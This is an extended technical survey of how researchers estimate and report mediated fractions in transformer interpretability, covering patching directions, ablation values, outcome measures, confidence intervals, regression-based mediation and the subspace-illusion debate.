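A researcher who doesn't want to choose between denoising and noising can run both and combine them. Shih, Winnicki and Cao (2026), in *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?*, study pairs of prompts that make the same false claim, once with high authority and once with low. They count how often the model answers with the claim, swap part of the activations in both directions, add the two resulting changes, and divide by the original difference between the prompts. They call the result "gap closure". If the high-authority prompt is the clean one,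 then

gap closure = denoising fraction + noising fraction

Gap closure reaches 200% if each swap reproduces the whole difference. The paper's "mediation index" is half the gap closure, so it reaches 100%. For Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, the paper reports a gap closure of 68%, which means that the average swap reproduced about one third of the difference rather than two thirds.

The average of the two fractions assigns half of the interaction to the mediator and half to the rest of the model. Conveniently, the averages for the mediator and the rest of the model always sum to 100%. But very different mechanisms can have the same average. All three toy cases (partial cooperation, a backup route, and a mediator that is useless alone) have a gap closure of 100% and an average of 50%.

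Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026), in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, also average two directions, but they penalise overshoot. Their prompts contain 200 symbols, either B or C, and they measure how the number of Bs shifts a model's preference between two answer words. For each direction, their "match" score is

match = 1 − |total effect − change produced by the patch| ÷ |total effect|

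The match equals the ordinary fraction up to 100%, then falls. A patch that produces 125% of the effect has a match of 75%, and one that produces 250% has a match of −50%. A negative match can therefore come from a patch that pushes the output the right way but much too far. Li and colleagues also report each direction separately, because the average can hide a weak one.

| Score | In terms of the two fractions | If each swap reproduces the full effect | Partial cooperation |
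|---|---|---|---|
| Normalised recovery | Denoising | 100% | 25% |
| 1 − pure direct ÷ total | Noising | 100% | 75% |
| Gap closure | Sum | 200% | 100% |
| Mediation index | Average | 100% | 50% |
| Mean match | Average, with overshoot penalised | 100% | 50% |

### Negative fractions and fractions above 100%

A mediated fraction can be read as a share of the total effect only if the mediator and the remaining routes change the output in the same direction. If the indirect effect is 6 and the direct effect is −2, the total effect is 4 and the mediated fraction is 150%. If the two values are swapped, the mediated fraction is −50%.

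*Quantifying Inconsistent Mediation* (Sium, Shafee and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a trial of a programme that discouraged steroid use among high-school football players. The programme lowered the players' intention to use steroids by 0.139 overall. It also increased the number of reasons they had for using steroids, and this path raised the intention by 0.042. Dividing the effect through this path by the overall effect gives −30%, which can't be interpreted as a share.

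As the direct and mediated paths cancel more, the total effect shrinks and the mediated fraction grows. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (Mahale, 2026) gives an extreme example with a four-step toy AI agent. A retrieval step determines half of the outcome directly and the other half through a later tool call, which usually repeats the retrieved value. In about one run in ten, the tool call inverts the value and the two halves cancel exactly. The total effect of the retrieval is then zero, although its direct effect still has a size of 0.25, and the mediated fraction is undefined. When the paths cancel only partly, the fraction can exceed 100%, so a component with opposing paths can rank above one that works entirely through the mediator.

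*Mechanism-Level Evaluation for Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports noising fractions for gender bias and treats values outside the usual range as a product of the arithmetic, not as evidence that one path compensates for another. Fractions for subspaces that researchers fit to a behaviour can exceed 100% for other reasons, which belong in the discussion of fitted mediators.

Sium and colleagues propose two measures that stay between 0 and 1:

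magnitude share = |indirect| ÷ (|direct| + |indirect|)

degree of suppression = 1 − |total| ÷ (|direct| + |indirect|)

In the steroid trial, the magnitude share is 0.19 and the degree of suppression is 0.38. The magnitude share equals the ordinary fraction when the direct and indirect effects have the same sign. Both measures assume that these effects sum to the total effect. In a transformer, the researcher must still choose a pair of effects that does, and the values depend on that choice. The magnitude share also discards the sign, so it should be reported with the degree of suppression or the raw effects.

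### The outcome measure

Even with the runs fixed, the fraction depends on what the researcher measures. Suppose a model has two possible answers, and changing the prompt raises the logit difference in favour of the right answer from −4 to 2. The table gives the denoising fraction for two patches.

| Logit difference after patching | Fraction by logit difference | Fraction by probability | Fraction by chosen answer |
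|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 50% | 29% | 0% |
| 1 | 83% | 83% | 100% |

Probability hardly changes while the logit difference is strongly negative, then rises quickly around zero. The chosen answer changes only when the difference crosses zero. A mediator that moves every prompt's logit difference halfway could therefore score 50% on logits and anything from 0% to 100% on the rate of choosing an answer, depending on where the differences start.

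Zhang and Nanda found such differences between measures. They used 145 pairs of factual prompts, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in", and restored MLP outputs in GPT-2 XL at each token, five layers at a time. When they measured probability, the total effect at the last token of the landmark's name was 4.33 times the total at the middle tokens. When they measured the logit difference, it was only 1.22 times. With a different way of corrupting the prompt, the ratios were 1.74 and 0.77, so the last token had the larger effect on probability but the middle tokens had the larger effect on the logit difference.

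Probability can also miss components that harm the right answer. In the indirect-object task, L11H10 is one of the two negative name movers. On the corrupted prompt, the model gave the original name a probability of only 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than that. Patching L11H10 lowered it by 0.022, which did not reach the detection threshold of two standard deviations from the average across heads. The logit difference has no such floor, and it detected the head. When the corrupted prompt contained three unrelated names, the original name's probability fell to 0.0005, and the probability measure missed both negative name movers.

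They therefore recommend the logit difference. It also cancels the effect of a head that raises the logits of all names equally. Their experiments used models of at most 6 billion parameters, so the size of the disagreements may be different in larger models. The argument about the floor applies to models of any size, since a probability can't fall below zero.

The logit difference ignores every token except the two answers, so a patch that wrecks the model's output may still reverse their order. *Test, then Route* therefore reports the fraction alongside the rate at which the answer flips, and counts a flip only if the two answers together keep at least 30% of the probability. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) reports the logit difference together with each answer's log-probability, so readers can see whether a patch raised the log-probability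 of the right answer or lowered that of the wrong one.

### The replacement value

Many researchers replace a component's activation with zeros, an average over some set of prompts, or random noise, rather than with its value on the paired prompt. They call all these procedures ablation. The resulting percentages aren't strictly mediated fractions and can differ a lot.

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that zero is an arbitrary value that need not be neutral for the model. An average or a value from another prompt is closer to what later layers normally receive, but it also removes less information. Miller and colleagues explain that both replacements delete the information that varies across the chosen prompts and keep whatever is constant. If every prompt in the set calls for a name, the replaced component can still contribute to outputting one.

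They demonstrate this with a tiny Tracr model that outputs, at each position, the proportion of earlier characters that are "x". One connection carries only the positions of the characters, which are the same for every input. The connection counts as part of the circuit if the test replaces its value with zeros, which destroys the position information, but not if the test uses the value from another input, which changes nothing. Three automatic search methods that replace activations with values from other inputs appeared to fail when earlier researchers scored them against the zero-ablation circuit. All three perfectly recovered the circuit defined by their own replacement rule.

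The effect is large in a trained model too. Wang and colleagues had reported that their indirect-object circuit recovered 87% of the full logit difference. Miller and colleagues kept the circuit and varied the test:

- Replacing connections between components, instead of whole components, gave substantially higher scores.
- Values from individual prompts gave lower scores than averages did.
- Replacing activations at every token position, instead of sparing the positions that the circuit specifies, also lowered the scores.
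- Enlarging the set of prompts behind the average raised them.

The version closest to the original hypothesis, with connections at specified positions, had a median well above 100%. None of this requires changing the model or the circuit. A comparison of seven well-known studies also found that no two used the same procedure.

Later work also found that results depend on the values used for ablation. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), circuits kept an accuracy of 0.14 to 0.68 when the rest of the model was set to its average values, but accuracy collapsed in the larger models when the rest was set to zero. Circuits had a small advantage on the group of inputs used to find them, which was statistically significant in every model with values from other prompts but in none with averages. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tested how well the effect of ablating one head identifies the backup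 heads in the indirect-object circuit. The score, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.60 with zeros, 0.69 with values from other prompts and 0.75 with averages.

No replacement rule is always the strictest. Using values from other prompts lowered the score of the indirect-object circuit, but *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) found that good scores were much easier to obtain with activation patching than with averages, and that the circuits found with patching were less complete. A high score under zero ablation does not always identify important components either. In *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026), a comparison set of heads preserved performance well when all other heads were zeroed, but zeroing the set itself did much less damage than zeroing the circuit. The paper suggests that this could be due to redundancy or to the removal of interfering heads.

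How researchers corrupt the prompt matters for the same reasons. Some add random noise to the embeddings instead of changing a word. Zhang and Nanda tried both on the indirect-object task and then restored the S-inhibition heads. The normalised recovery was 104% after changing a word but 49% after adding noise. On ordinary prompts, the name-mover heads put an average of 0.58 of their attention on the right name. Under noise, they put 0.26 on one name and 0.21 on the other, and restoring the S-inhibition heads did not bring back the normal pattern. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise disrupts parts of the model that a realistic prompt would leave working.

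### Averaging over prompts

Researchers can average the indirect and total effects over prompt pairs and then divide the first mean by the second, or they can divide within each pair and then average the fractions. For example, if two pairs have total effects of 4 and 0.1 and indirect effects of 1 and 0.2, averaging first gives a mean indirect effect of 0.6 and a mean total effect of 2.05, for a mediated fraction of 29%. Dividing first gives fractions of 25% and 200%, which average 112.5%.

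The ratio of means is also an average of the separate fractions, weighted by each pair's total effect. The pair with a total effect of 0.1 therefore has very little weight. In the mean of ratios it has as much weight as the other pair, even though it barely shows the behaviour. Miller and colleagues saw this on the indirect-object circuit, where averaging the separate percentages gave substantially higher results than the original method of averaging before dividing. A few prompts had values in the tens of thousands of percent.

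A small total effect also amplifies errors in the fraction for a whole experiment. Li and colleagues measured a total effect of 0.239 with one arrangement of the symbols and 3.184 with another. An error of 0.1 in the indirect effect would change the first fraction by 42 percentage points and the second by 3.

Some researchers keep the separate fractions but limit the influence of extreme values. *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) discards pairs with small denominators, which left 229 of 256 pairs in one task. The result describes only prompts on which the behaviour is strong. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) sets values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1 before averaging. This clipping can make noise look like an effect. If an irrelevant component scores −50% on one pair and 50% on another, the ordinary mean is 0%, but the mean after clipping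 is 25%.

For most purposes the ratio of means is the better summary, particularly when the outcome is the chosen answer, because a single pair's total effect is then often exactly zero and its fraction is undefined. The ratio of means fails if the total effect is positive on some prompts and negative on others, because the denominator then averages towards zero. It also hides variation between prompts, so researchers should report the spread of the effects beside it.

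### Confidence intervals

A different sample of prompts would give a different fraction. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) observes that researchers seldom report this uncertainty for circuits. The most common remedy is the paired bootstrap, which imitates new samples by drawing from the one at hand:

1. For each of n prompt pairs, store the total effect and the indirect effect together.
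2. Draw n pairs at random, putting each back after drawing it, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
3. Divide the mean indirect effect of the drawn pairs by their mean total effect.
4. Repeat this several thousand times and sort the results.
5. Take the values that cut off the lowest and highest 2.5% as the 95% interval.

Keeping the two effects of a pair together matters because they usually rise and fall together, which makes their ratio more stable than either effect alone. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* uses a version of this procedure for the average effect at each layer, with 160 pairs and 10,000 draws. It tests 36 layers without correcting for multiple comparisons, so about two of the intervals would exclude zero by chance if no layer had an effect.

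The bootstrap treats the drawn units as independent, but prompts often aren't, because researchers write many of them from the same few facts. In a comparison between two tasks, Shih and colleagues had 400 pairs of prompts about colours but only 36 subjects, such as grass, so they drew whole subjects and kept all the pairs about each one together. With k pairs per subject and a correlation ρ between them, the variance of an average grows by a factor of about 1 + (k − 1)ρ. At 11 pairs per subject and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 3, and the correct interval is about 1.7 times as wide as the one from drawing pairs. The interval of 61% to 75% for the 68% gap closure comes from drawing pairs.

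In three of the four arrangements that Li and colleagues use, the number of Bs completely determines the prompt, so their evaluation batches contain repeated copies of one input. Running the same prompt again adds no information, so they give no interval over prompts for those results.

#### Fieller intervals

The bootstrap can mislead when the total effect is close to zero. Fieller's method handles the denominator explicitly. Let m be the mean indirect effect and d the mean total effect, with standard errors s_m and s_d and covariance c. If θ is the true fraction, then m − θd should be zero apart from sampling error. The interval consists of every θ for which it is close enough to zero:

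(m − θd)² ≤ t² (s_m² − 2θc + θ²s_d²)

Here t is about 2 for 95% confidence. Collecting the powers of θ gives

θ²(d² − t²s_d²) − 2θ(md − t²c) + (m² − t²s_m²) ≤ 0

The first bracket is positive if d is more than t standard errors from zero, which means the total effect is statistically significant. The curve then opens upwards, and the values of θ that satisfy the inequality lie between its two roots. If the total effect is not significant, the curve opens downwards and the interval is unbounded.

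For example, let s_m be 0.3, s_d be 0.5 and c be zero. With m = 1 and d = 4, the estimate is 25% and the interval runs from 10% to 44%. With m = 0.2 and d = 0.8, the estimate is again 25%, but every value is compatible with the data. With m = 0.8 and d = 0.8, the set contains everything above 21% and everything below −376%. The last two results are correct, though they look strange. If the total effect might be zero, it might also have either sign, and dividing by it can give arbitrarily large positive or negative numbers.

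A percentile bootstrap would almost always return two finite limits in these cases, because it only sorts the ratios it has computed. Sium and colleagues simulated 10,000 datasets of 500 observations with a true total effect of 0.02 and a true fraction of −19. The estimated fractions ranged from about −13,785 to 24,332, with a median of −4.38. A researcher should therefore check that the total effect is clearly different from zero before reporting a fraction of it.

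Shih and colleagues used a Fieller interval for a related ratio. Swapping activations along two directions had 0.827 times the effect of swapping along four, with an interval of 0.754 to 0.900. The interval is nearly symmetrical because the effect in the denominator was large and precisely estimated.

#### Stopping early

Ordinary intervals also assume that the researcher fixed the number of prompts in advance. Someone who checks the result repeatedly and stops when it looks good will be wrong more than 5% of the time. Asiaee proposes intervals that remain valid at every check. Even the simplest version for a fixed sample needs 738 pairs to guarantee a margin of 5 percentage points, though methods that adapt to the observed variance needed 10 to 30 times fewer pairs in his experiments. These guarantees apply to the mean of the clipped fractions, so they don't correct the distortion that clipping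 introduces.

### What the intervals leave out

Most of these intervals cover only the uncertainty from sampling prompts. If researchers estimated the mediator from data, for instance as a direction in activation space, a new sample would give a slightly different mediator. Shih and colleagues state that they hold their directions fixed throughout the bootstrap. They also re-estimated the direction at one layer from ten random halves of the subjects, and the resulting directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.96, where 1 means identical. This suggests that the omitted uncertainty is modest at that layer, but we can't calculate from it how much wider the fraction's interval should be. To include this uncertainty, a researcher would refit the direction in every bootstrap draw and test it on subjects not used in the fit.

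Selection causes a similar problem, because a head that ranks first among 144 probably owes part of its score to luck. Researchers should therefore measure its fraction again on new prompts. Shih and colleagues disclose that, for an experiment on transfer between tasks, they chose the comparisons to report from 113 outcomes and 52 contrasts after seeing the original result. Their intervals do not account for that choice. Researchers also need a test against controls to show that a mediator does better than an irrelevant one, because an interval that excludes zero does not establish this.

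Each interval is also computed for one choice of outcome measure, replacement value and averaging method, and these choices can matter more than the sample of prompts. Mahale cites a companion study that varied seven such choices when testing a claim about a circuit. In 73.2% of the pairs of defensible analyses it compared, the claim held under one analysis and failed under the other.

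## Estimating mediation by regression when the mediator is only measured

Patching requires a mediator that the researcher can overwrite. In some language-model studies, researchers only measure the mediator, such as a confidence score or the mix of languages in a model's written reasoning, and estimate its share of the effect by regression. Psychologists and epidemiologists developed this method to study attitudes and bodily processes that they could rarely set. Unlike patching, it requires assuming that the mediator and the outcome have no hidden common causes.

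### The regressions

Let X be whatever the researcher varies, such as a prompt or a steering vector (a vector added to the residual stream to change the model's behaviour). X is 1 when the change is present and 0 when it is absent. One regression predicts the mediator and another predicts the outcome:

M = constant + αX

Y = constant + τ′X + βM

The coefficient α is the effect of X on the mediator, β is the difference in outcome between cases with the same X whose mediators differ by one unit, and τ′ is the direct effect. The product-of-coefficients method estimates the indirect effect as αβ. The difference method fits a third regression without the mediator, Y = constant + τX, and estimates the indirect effect as τ − τ′. Substituting the first equation into the second shows that τ = τ′ + αβ, so the two methods agree when all the regressions are linear.

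Suppose steering raises a model's confidence by 0.2, and among runs with the same steering, each one-unit increase in confidence is associated with a 1.5-point drop in a score for declining to answer. The indirect effect is 0.2 × (−1.5) = −0.3. If the total effect is −0.4, the direct effect is −0.1 and the mediated fraction is 75%.

Imai, Keele and Yamamoto (2010), in *Identification, Inference and Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Mediation Effects*, set out what such a calculation is meant to estimate. Their average causal mediation effect (ACME) is the average over cases of

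Y(x, M(1)) − Y(x, M(0))

where x is held at 0 or at 1. If X = 1 is the clean input, the ACME is the average pure indirect effect for x = 0 and the average total indirect effect for x = 1. The regressions above force the two to be equal, because β is the same for both values of X. A researcher who suspects an interaction can add a term γXM to the outcome regression. The pure indirect effect is then αβ, the total indirect effect is α(β + γ), and the interaction is αγ.

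### What randomising the input leaves open

The 75% in the example is correct only if changing a model's confidence would really change its score by 1.5 per unit. Suppose that it would not, and that a hidden property of each question, its easiness E, raises confidence and separately lowers the score. Leaving out the constants, the true equations are

M = 0.2X + E

Y = −0.4X − 1.5E

Since E = M − 0.2X, the second equation is equivalent to Y = −0.1X − 1.5M. The regression therefore gives the same coefficients as before and the same 75%, even though confidence has no effect on the outcome. Patching the confidence would give a mediated fraction of 0%. More data would not help, and neither would randomising the steering, because E is already independent of X. Randomisation removes confounding from the estimates of α and τ, but not from the estimate of β.

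The required assumption, which Imai and colleagues call sequential ignorability, has two parts. First, X is unrelated to anything else that affects the mediator or the outcome. Randomising X ensures this. Second, among cases with the same X and the same recorded background, the mediator's value is unrelated to the outcomes those cases would have at any setting of the mediator.

Their main example is an experiment in which 136 students watched a news report that presented a Ku Klux Klan rally either as a matter of free speech or as a threat to public order. The public-order report raised the importance that students gave to public order by 0.67 points on a seven-point scale and lowered their tolerance for the Klan by 0.54, although the second difference was not statistically significant. The researchers randomised which report students watched, but not how much importance they gave to public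 order. If conservative students cared more about public order and were also more sympathetic to the Klan, the regression would understate how much of the effect ran through concern for public order, so a hidden cause can make the estimated mediated fraction too small as well as too large.

Adding a recorded common cause of the mediator and the outcome to the regression helps only if X does not affect that cause. This condition failed in the CPR study. In a transformer, a steering vector can alter almost every later activation, and the condition fails for any altered activation that influences both the recorded mediator and the answer.

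Agreement between the product and difference methods does not rule out unmeasured confounding, which biased both by similar amounts in the simulations of *Mendelian randomisation for mediation analysis*. Imai and colleagues instead recommend a sensitivity analysis, which calculates how the estimate would change if there were a hidden common cause of a given strength.

### Yes-or-no outcomes

When the outcome is a choice, such as answering or abstaining, researchers usually fit logistic regressions. The product and difference methods then disagree even without hidden causes, because a logistic regression scales its coefficients to a fixed amount of unexplained variation. Adding a mediator that predicts the outcome leaves less variation unexplained, which scales the other coefficients up. τ′ and β are therefore on a larger scale than τ.

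*Comparison of logistic-regression based methods for simple mediation analysis* (Rijnhart, Twisk and colleagues, 2019) compares three formulas for the mediated fraction that are equivalent in linear regression. It applies them to simulated data and to a Dutch cohort of 360 people, with heart rate as the proposed mediator between body fat and the elasticity of an artery.

| Formula | Simulation (true value 37.5%) | Cohort, heart rate split into high and low |
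|---|---|---|
| αβ ÷ (αβ + τ′) | 37.8% | 25% |
| αβ ÷ τ | 40.7% | 32% |
| 1 − τ′ ÷ τ | 33.1% | 6% |

They recommend the first formula, which takes all its outcome coefficients from one regression. The disagreement in the cohort was larger partly because the mediator was also a yes-or-no variable. *Statistical Mediation Analysis for Models with a Binary Mediator* gives an example in which the mediator is present in 50% of one group and 20% of the other, and β is 0.40. The indirect effect is 0.12 if α is the difference in probability (0.30) and 0.56 if α is the difference in log-odds (1.39).

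Language-model researchers can often avoid these problems by using the logit difference between two answers as the outcome and fitting linear regressions.

### Confidence and abstention

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, combined steering with regression. They gave Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google, 500 factual questions, each with four possible answers and an option to abstain. To build the steering vector, they averaged the model's activations on 25 questions where it was much more confident in its best answer than in abstaining, and subtracted the average on 25 questions where that margin was small. They added the vector or its negative at eight strengths. Averaged over layers 30 to 40, abstention fell from 66.5% under the strongest steering toward low confidence to 7.0% under the strongest steering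 toward high confidence.

The analysis includes two mediators at once. The first is the change in confidence in the best real answer minus the change in confidence in the abstention option. The second is a "policy shift", the change in how likely the model is to abstain at a given level of confidence. The coefficients below are on the log-odds scale.

| Path | Effect | 95% interval | Reported share of total |
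|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | −0.55 | −0.65 to −0.47 | 67.1% |
| Policy | −0.22 | −0.24 to −0.19 | 26.2% |
| Direct | −0.32 | not given | not given |
| Total | −0.82 | −0.89 to −0.67 | 100% |

The three paths sum to −1.09, a third more than the total. Kumaran and colleagues attribute the gap to the logistic model and argue that the relative contributions remain interpretable. The choice of denominator changes each mediator's share of the total but not the ratio between them, which is about 2.5 to 1. The reported shares add up to 93.3%, whereas the difference method would give 61% and the formula that Rijnhart and colleagues recommend would give 71% (about 50% for confidence and 20% for policy).

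The steering experiment is good evidence that the vector changes abstention, but much weaker evidence about what mediates the effect. Kumaran and colleagues state the assumption that nothing unmeasured confounds steering and abstention, and their design satisfies it because they set the steering themselves. The regression also assumes that nothing unmeasured confounds confidence and abstention. They partly address this by measuring each change in confidence from the same question's unsteered baseline and by controlling for difficulty, which left the share attributed to confidence at 71.0%. Neither step accounts for other activations that the vector changes.

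The first mediator also overlaps with the outcome. The model picks its most probable option, so it abstains when its confidence in abstaining exceeds its confidence in every real answer. The mediator is the change in this margin. Any intervention that made the model abstain more often would shift the margin, even if it did not act on confidence in any meaningful sense. The policy mediator has a similar defect because it comes from curves fitted to the abstentions themselves. A better mediator would be the model's confidence on the same questions without an abstention option. The study uses this measure elsewhere to predict abstention, but a mediation analysis would also require measuring it under steering.

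### Languages in written reasoning

Models that reason in text before answering sometimes mix languages. In *Think Multilingual, Not Harder*, Lin and Jurgens (2026) asked whether training can improve accuracy by changing how models mix them. They fine-tuned three models on six kinds of task in seven languages, producing 120 variants, and collected 80,532 responses from the variants and the original models. The mediator is a set of features of the reasoning text, including its dominant language, how often it switches languages, whether it switches just before the answer, and another model's ratings of how fluent and accurate the switches are.

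A logistic regression predicts whether an answer is correct from the training task and these features, with adjustments for the base model, the question and the language. Lin and Jurgens then use it to predict accuracy in three situations:

1. the original model with its own features
2. the fine-tuned model with the original model's features
3. the fine-tuned model with its own features

The step from the first to the second is the direct effect, and the step from the second to the third is the ACME. These are regression estimates of the pure direct effect and the total indirect effect, so they sum exactly to the total effect. Because every model answered every question, the researchers could use the observed features and did not need a regression to predict the mediator.

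| Training task | Total effect, percentage points (95% interval) | ACME, percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| General translation into English | −0.08 (−1.08 to 0.85) | 0.56 (0.34 to 0.80) |
| Translating the questions into English | 0.08 (−0.91 to 0.99) | 0.14 (0.04 to 0.25) |
| Reasoning in English | −0.27 (−1.16 to 0.56) | 0.03 (−0.06 to 0.12) |
| Reasoning in the question's language | 0.29 (−0.52 to 1.18) | 0.05 (−0.05 to 0.15) |
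| Reasoning with a stronger model's switches | 0.35 (−0.51 to 1.27) | 0.00 (−0.09 to 0.08) |
| Reasoning with random switches | 0.27 (−0.61 to 1.09) | −0.05 (−0.14 to 0.03) |

General translation has a clear mediated effect but no detectable total effect. Its mediated fraction would be a meaningless −700%, and Lin and Jurgens sensibly report percentage points instead. The ACME has a narrower interval than the total effect because it compares two predictions for the same training task, so most of the uncertainty about the task's direct effect cancels.

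The pooled ACME was 0.56, but it also varied widely between models. It was 2.22 points for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, −0.18 for Phi-4-reasoning and −0.14 for Qwen3-8B, whose interval includes zero. By language, it ranged from −0.61 for Hindi to 1.46 for Yoruba.

Hidden common causes are easy to imagine here. A model that understands a question well will probably translate its terms accurately and answer it correctly, even if the translation contributes nothing to the answer. The adjustments account for how hard each question is across models and how hard each language is in general, but not for how well a particular model understood a particular question in a particular language. Lin and Jurgens describe the ACME as the gain in accuracy that the switching behaviours *predict*, which is safer than a causal reading.

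### Attention after an edit to the weights

Shihab, Akhter and colleagues (2026) were more cautious with a similar regression in *Spectral Tail Interventions in Decoder-Only Language Models*. A weight matrix can be broken down into directions, each with a strength called a singular value, and they deleted the strongest 1% of these directions in selected layers. In Llama-3.1-8B, doing this to the matrices that determine attention weights lowered the score on a set of school mathematics problems by 25.1 points.

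They measured two possible mediators in 400 pairs of responses from before and after such a deletion. The entropy of selected heads' attention, which is higher when a head spreads its attention more evenly, rose by 42%, and the share of attention on the tokens relevant to the problem fell by 18 percentage points. Errors in which the model assigned a value to the wrong person or quantity rose by 21 points. Adding both attention measures to the regression shrank the coefficient of the edit by 46%.

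This would be a mediated fraction of 46% by the difference method. Shihab and colleagues decline to interpret it causally because they did not randomise the mediators, which "may share unmeasured causes". They also decline to assign a causal percentage to either attention measure separately. This seems right, because the deletion could damage some other computation, and that damage could both scatter attention and cause errors. The regression would then attribute those errors to attention.

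### Choosing between regression and patching

Patching replaces β with an experiment, such as the denoising runs in *Do Factual Recall Mechanisms Carry over from Text to Speech* (2026), and gives a value for each prompt. A regression gives an average that depends on how the mediator varies across the data, and it can estimate the interaction only if the researcher includes a term for it.

Regression is a poor substitute for patching where patching is possible. Shihab and colleagues could have tested the role of attention by saving the intact model's attention weights and inserting them into the edited model. If the errors had persisted, the edit would not have caused them mainly through attention.

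Regression is sometimes the only practical choice. Outside researchers cannot change the activations of many commercial models, and a researcher may have only stored responses. The need for regression is clearest when the mediator is spread over long generated text. No single activation holds the frequency of language switches across thousands of tokens, and rewriting the text to change that frequency would also change its wording and perhaps its argument. Some combinations of feature values are also impossible, since text without switches has no switching fluency, so Lin and Jurgens estimate one effect for all the features together.

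If researchers control the text that a model reads before answering, they can give the original model the fine-tuned model's complete reasoning and ask only for the answer. This intermediate experiment would measure the effect that passes through the text as a whole. It would not separate the mix of languages from the quality of the reasoning, so a claim about the mix alone would still depend on regression.

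## Directions and fitted subspaces as mediators

Replacing the whole output of a head or layer changes all the information it carries. To study a single feature, such as the order of two names, researchers often use a smaller mediator, the activation's coordinate along one direction. They have to find this direction first, and searching for one with a large effect can inflate the mediated fraction.

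### Finding a direction and swapping its coordinate

The simplest way to find a direction is to take the difference between the average activations with and without the feature, as Kumaran and colleagues did for their confidence vector, and scale it to length 1. This difference of means uses the activations and the prompts' labels, but not the effect of any patch.

Distributed alignment search (DAS), a method from Geiger and colleagues, uses gradient descent to find a direction. The researcher starts with a random direction, patches the coordinate along it, and measures how far the output is from the desired answer. The researcher then adjusts the direction in small steps to reduce this error over many pairs of prompts.

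Let h_b be the activation on the prompt that the model is running (the base) and h_s the activation on the other prompt (the source). For a direction d of length 1, the coordinate of h is the dot product d·h, and the swap is

patched activation = h_b + (d·h_s − d·h_b) d

Everything perpendicular to d keeps its base value. The swap is denoising if the base is the corrupted prompt and noising if it is the clean one. For a subspace, the researcher adds one such term for each of several mutually perpendicular directions. Shih and colleagues use such swaps in their study of stated authority.

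Steering adds αd to the activation, where the researcher chooses α. A swap instead takes the coordinate along d from a real source prompt, so its effect divided by the total effect is a mediated fraction. The same ratio for steering is not a mediated fraction, because it depends on the choice of α. A swap can still create an activation that no prompt produces, since it combines one coordinate from the source with all the others from the base.

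### The subspace illusion

A swap can change the output through a component that normally contributes nothing to the behaviour. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) calls this an interpretability illusion. It requires two perpendicular directions, one disconnected and one dormant. The activation along the disconnected direction varies with the input, but nothing later in the model depends on it. The activation along the dormant direction could change the output, but it has the same value on both prompts.

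Suppose a component has two coordinates, of which the first is disconnected and the second is dormant. Its activation is (1, 0) on the source prompt and (−1, 0) on the base prompt, and the component adds only its second coordinate to the output. The total effect is 2, and all of it bypasses the component.

| Part swapped into the base run | Resulting activation | Change in output | Mediated fraction |
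|---|---|---|---|
| First coordinate | (1, 0) | 0 | 0% |
| Second coordinate | (−1, 0) | 0 | 0% |
| Coordinate along (1, 1)/√2 | (0, 1) | 1 | 50% |
| Coordinate along (1, −1)/√2 | (0, −1) | −1 | −50% |
| Whole activation | (1, 0) | 0 | 0% |

The two prompts have different coordinates along the diagonal direction (1, 1)/√2 only because they differ along its disconnected component. Swapping the coordinate moves the activation along the whole diagonal, including its dormant component, which changes the output. If a mixed direction makes an angle α with the disconnected direction, the swap moves the activation along the dormant direction by an amount proportional to cos α sin α. Makelov and colleagues prove that an equal mixture, at 45°, therefore has the largest effect.

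They found a similar direction in GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task. In this task, the S-inhibition heads pass information to the name movers, including whether the repeated name came first or second. The MLP in layer 8 lies between the two groups of heads, but earlier work had found no significant role for it. At each position, a matrix maps this MLP's 3,072 activations to the 768 dimensions of the residual stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the activation space, three quarters of the total, must be disconnected from the MLP's output.

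Makelov and colleagues used DAS to fit one direction in the MLP and another in the residual stream after layer 8. They swapped coordinates along these directions between prompts that differ only in the order of the two names, and tested them on new names and sentence templates.

| Part swapped at the last token | Fall in logit difference | Answers changed to the repeated name |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
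| Fitted direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Its connected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Its disconnected part | 0% | 0.0% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Fitted direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The part of it that name movers use | 127.5% | 63.1% |

These percentages are shares of the original logit difference, with 100% meaning that the two names have equal logits. They are not mediated fractions. The right name is the same in both orders, so switching the whole prompt should barely change the logit difference.

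The direction in the MLP fits the pattern of the illusion. Its disconnected part has no effect on its own, but removing that part cuts the direction's effect from 46.7% to 13.5%. The two parts have lengths of 0.65 and 0.75, so the direction is close to an equal mixture of them. The direction in the residual stream keeps most of its effect in the same test, and Makelov and colleagues consider it faithful to the model's computation. It also closely matches a separate direction they derived from the name movers' attention, with a cosine similarity of 0.78.

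A further experiment suggests that the effect doesn't depend on anything the MLP learned. Makelov and colleagues gave a copy of the MLP random weights and fitted a direction to its activations. They then swapped the activation along that direction and added the resulting change in the copy's output to the real MLP's output. This reduced the logit difference even more than the original direction had. The random MLP had learned nothing about names, but its input carried the name-order signal and its output reached the name movers. Makelov and colleagues therefore expect such directions in most MLPs that lie between two communicating components. Larger subspaces don't avoid the problem, since a fitted subspace of 100 dimensions in the same MLP had an effect of 62%.

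### The dispute over the word "illusion"

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) accept that these directions are common but reject the label "illusion". Inputs naturally change activations in ways that later layers ignore, so a genuine representation can also have a disconnected part. They regard the published cases as facts about the network's geometry.

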